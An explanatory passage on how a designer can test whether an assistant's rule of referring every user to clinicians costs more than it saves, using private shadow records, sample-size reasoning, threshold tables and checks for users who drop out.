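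The designer can measure the loss without putting anyone at risk. The assistant still refers everyone, but first it privately records whether it would have answered directly and what it would have said. Clinicians, who don't see this record, then note what each patient turned out to need. Comparing the two sets of records shows how many people in each group the assistant would have handled correctly.

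The test needs enough people from the dangerous group. A test with 200 users would include only about 20. If the assistant spotted 18 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the designer couldn't tell whether it was above 75%. A test with 1,000 users would include about 100, and if the assistant spotted 90 of them, the plausible range would narrow to about 83% to 95%.

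#### Reviewing the rule as models improve

Suppose the assistant, at launch, would choose correctly for 90% of the first two groups but spot only 60% of the dangerous one. Full freedom would produce 6,870, which is 530 less than the referral rule. A year later, a new model chooses correctly for 95% of the first two groups and spots 90% of the dangerous one. Full freedom would now produce 8,235, so keeping the referral rule would leave users 835 a month worse off.

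The detection rate that the assistant needs also changes as it gets better with everyone else.

| Right choices in the first two groups | Share of the dangerous group it must spot |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 59% |

The designer should therefore repeat the private test on a fixed date and whenever the model changes. A new model could also be worse at spotting danger, so the result may justify tightening the rule.

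The test should include people who have stopped using the assistant. If 200 of the 300 people who needed only an answer give up and ask an ordinary chatbot, the assistant has 800 users left, and clinicians will find that 100 of them needed only an answer. That share would have fallen from 30% to 12.5%, so the rule would seem to waste fewer appointments, but only because people it served worst had left. A short survey asking former users where they went and what they were told would show whether they were better off.
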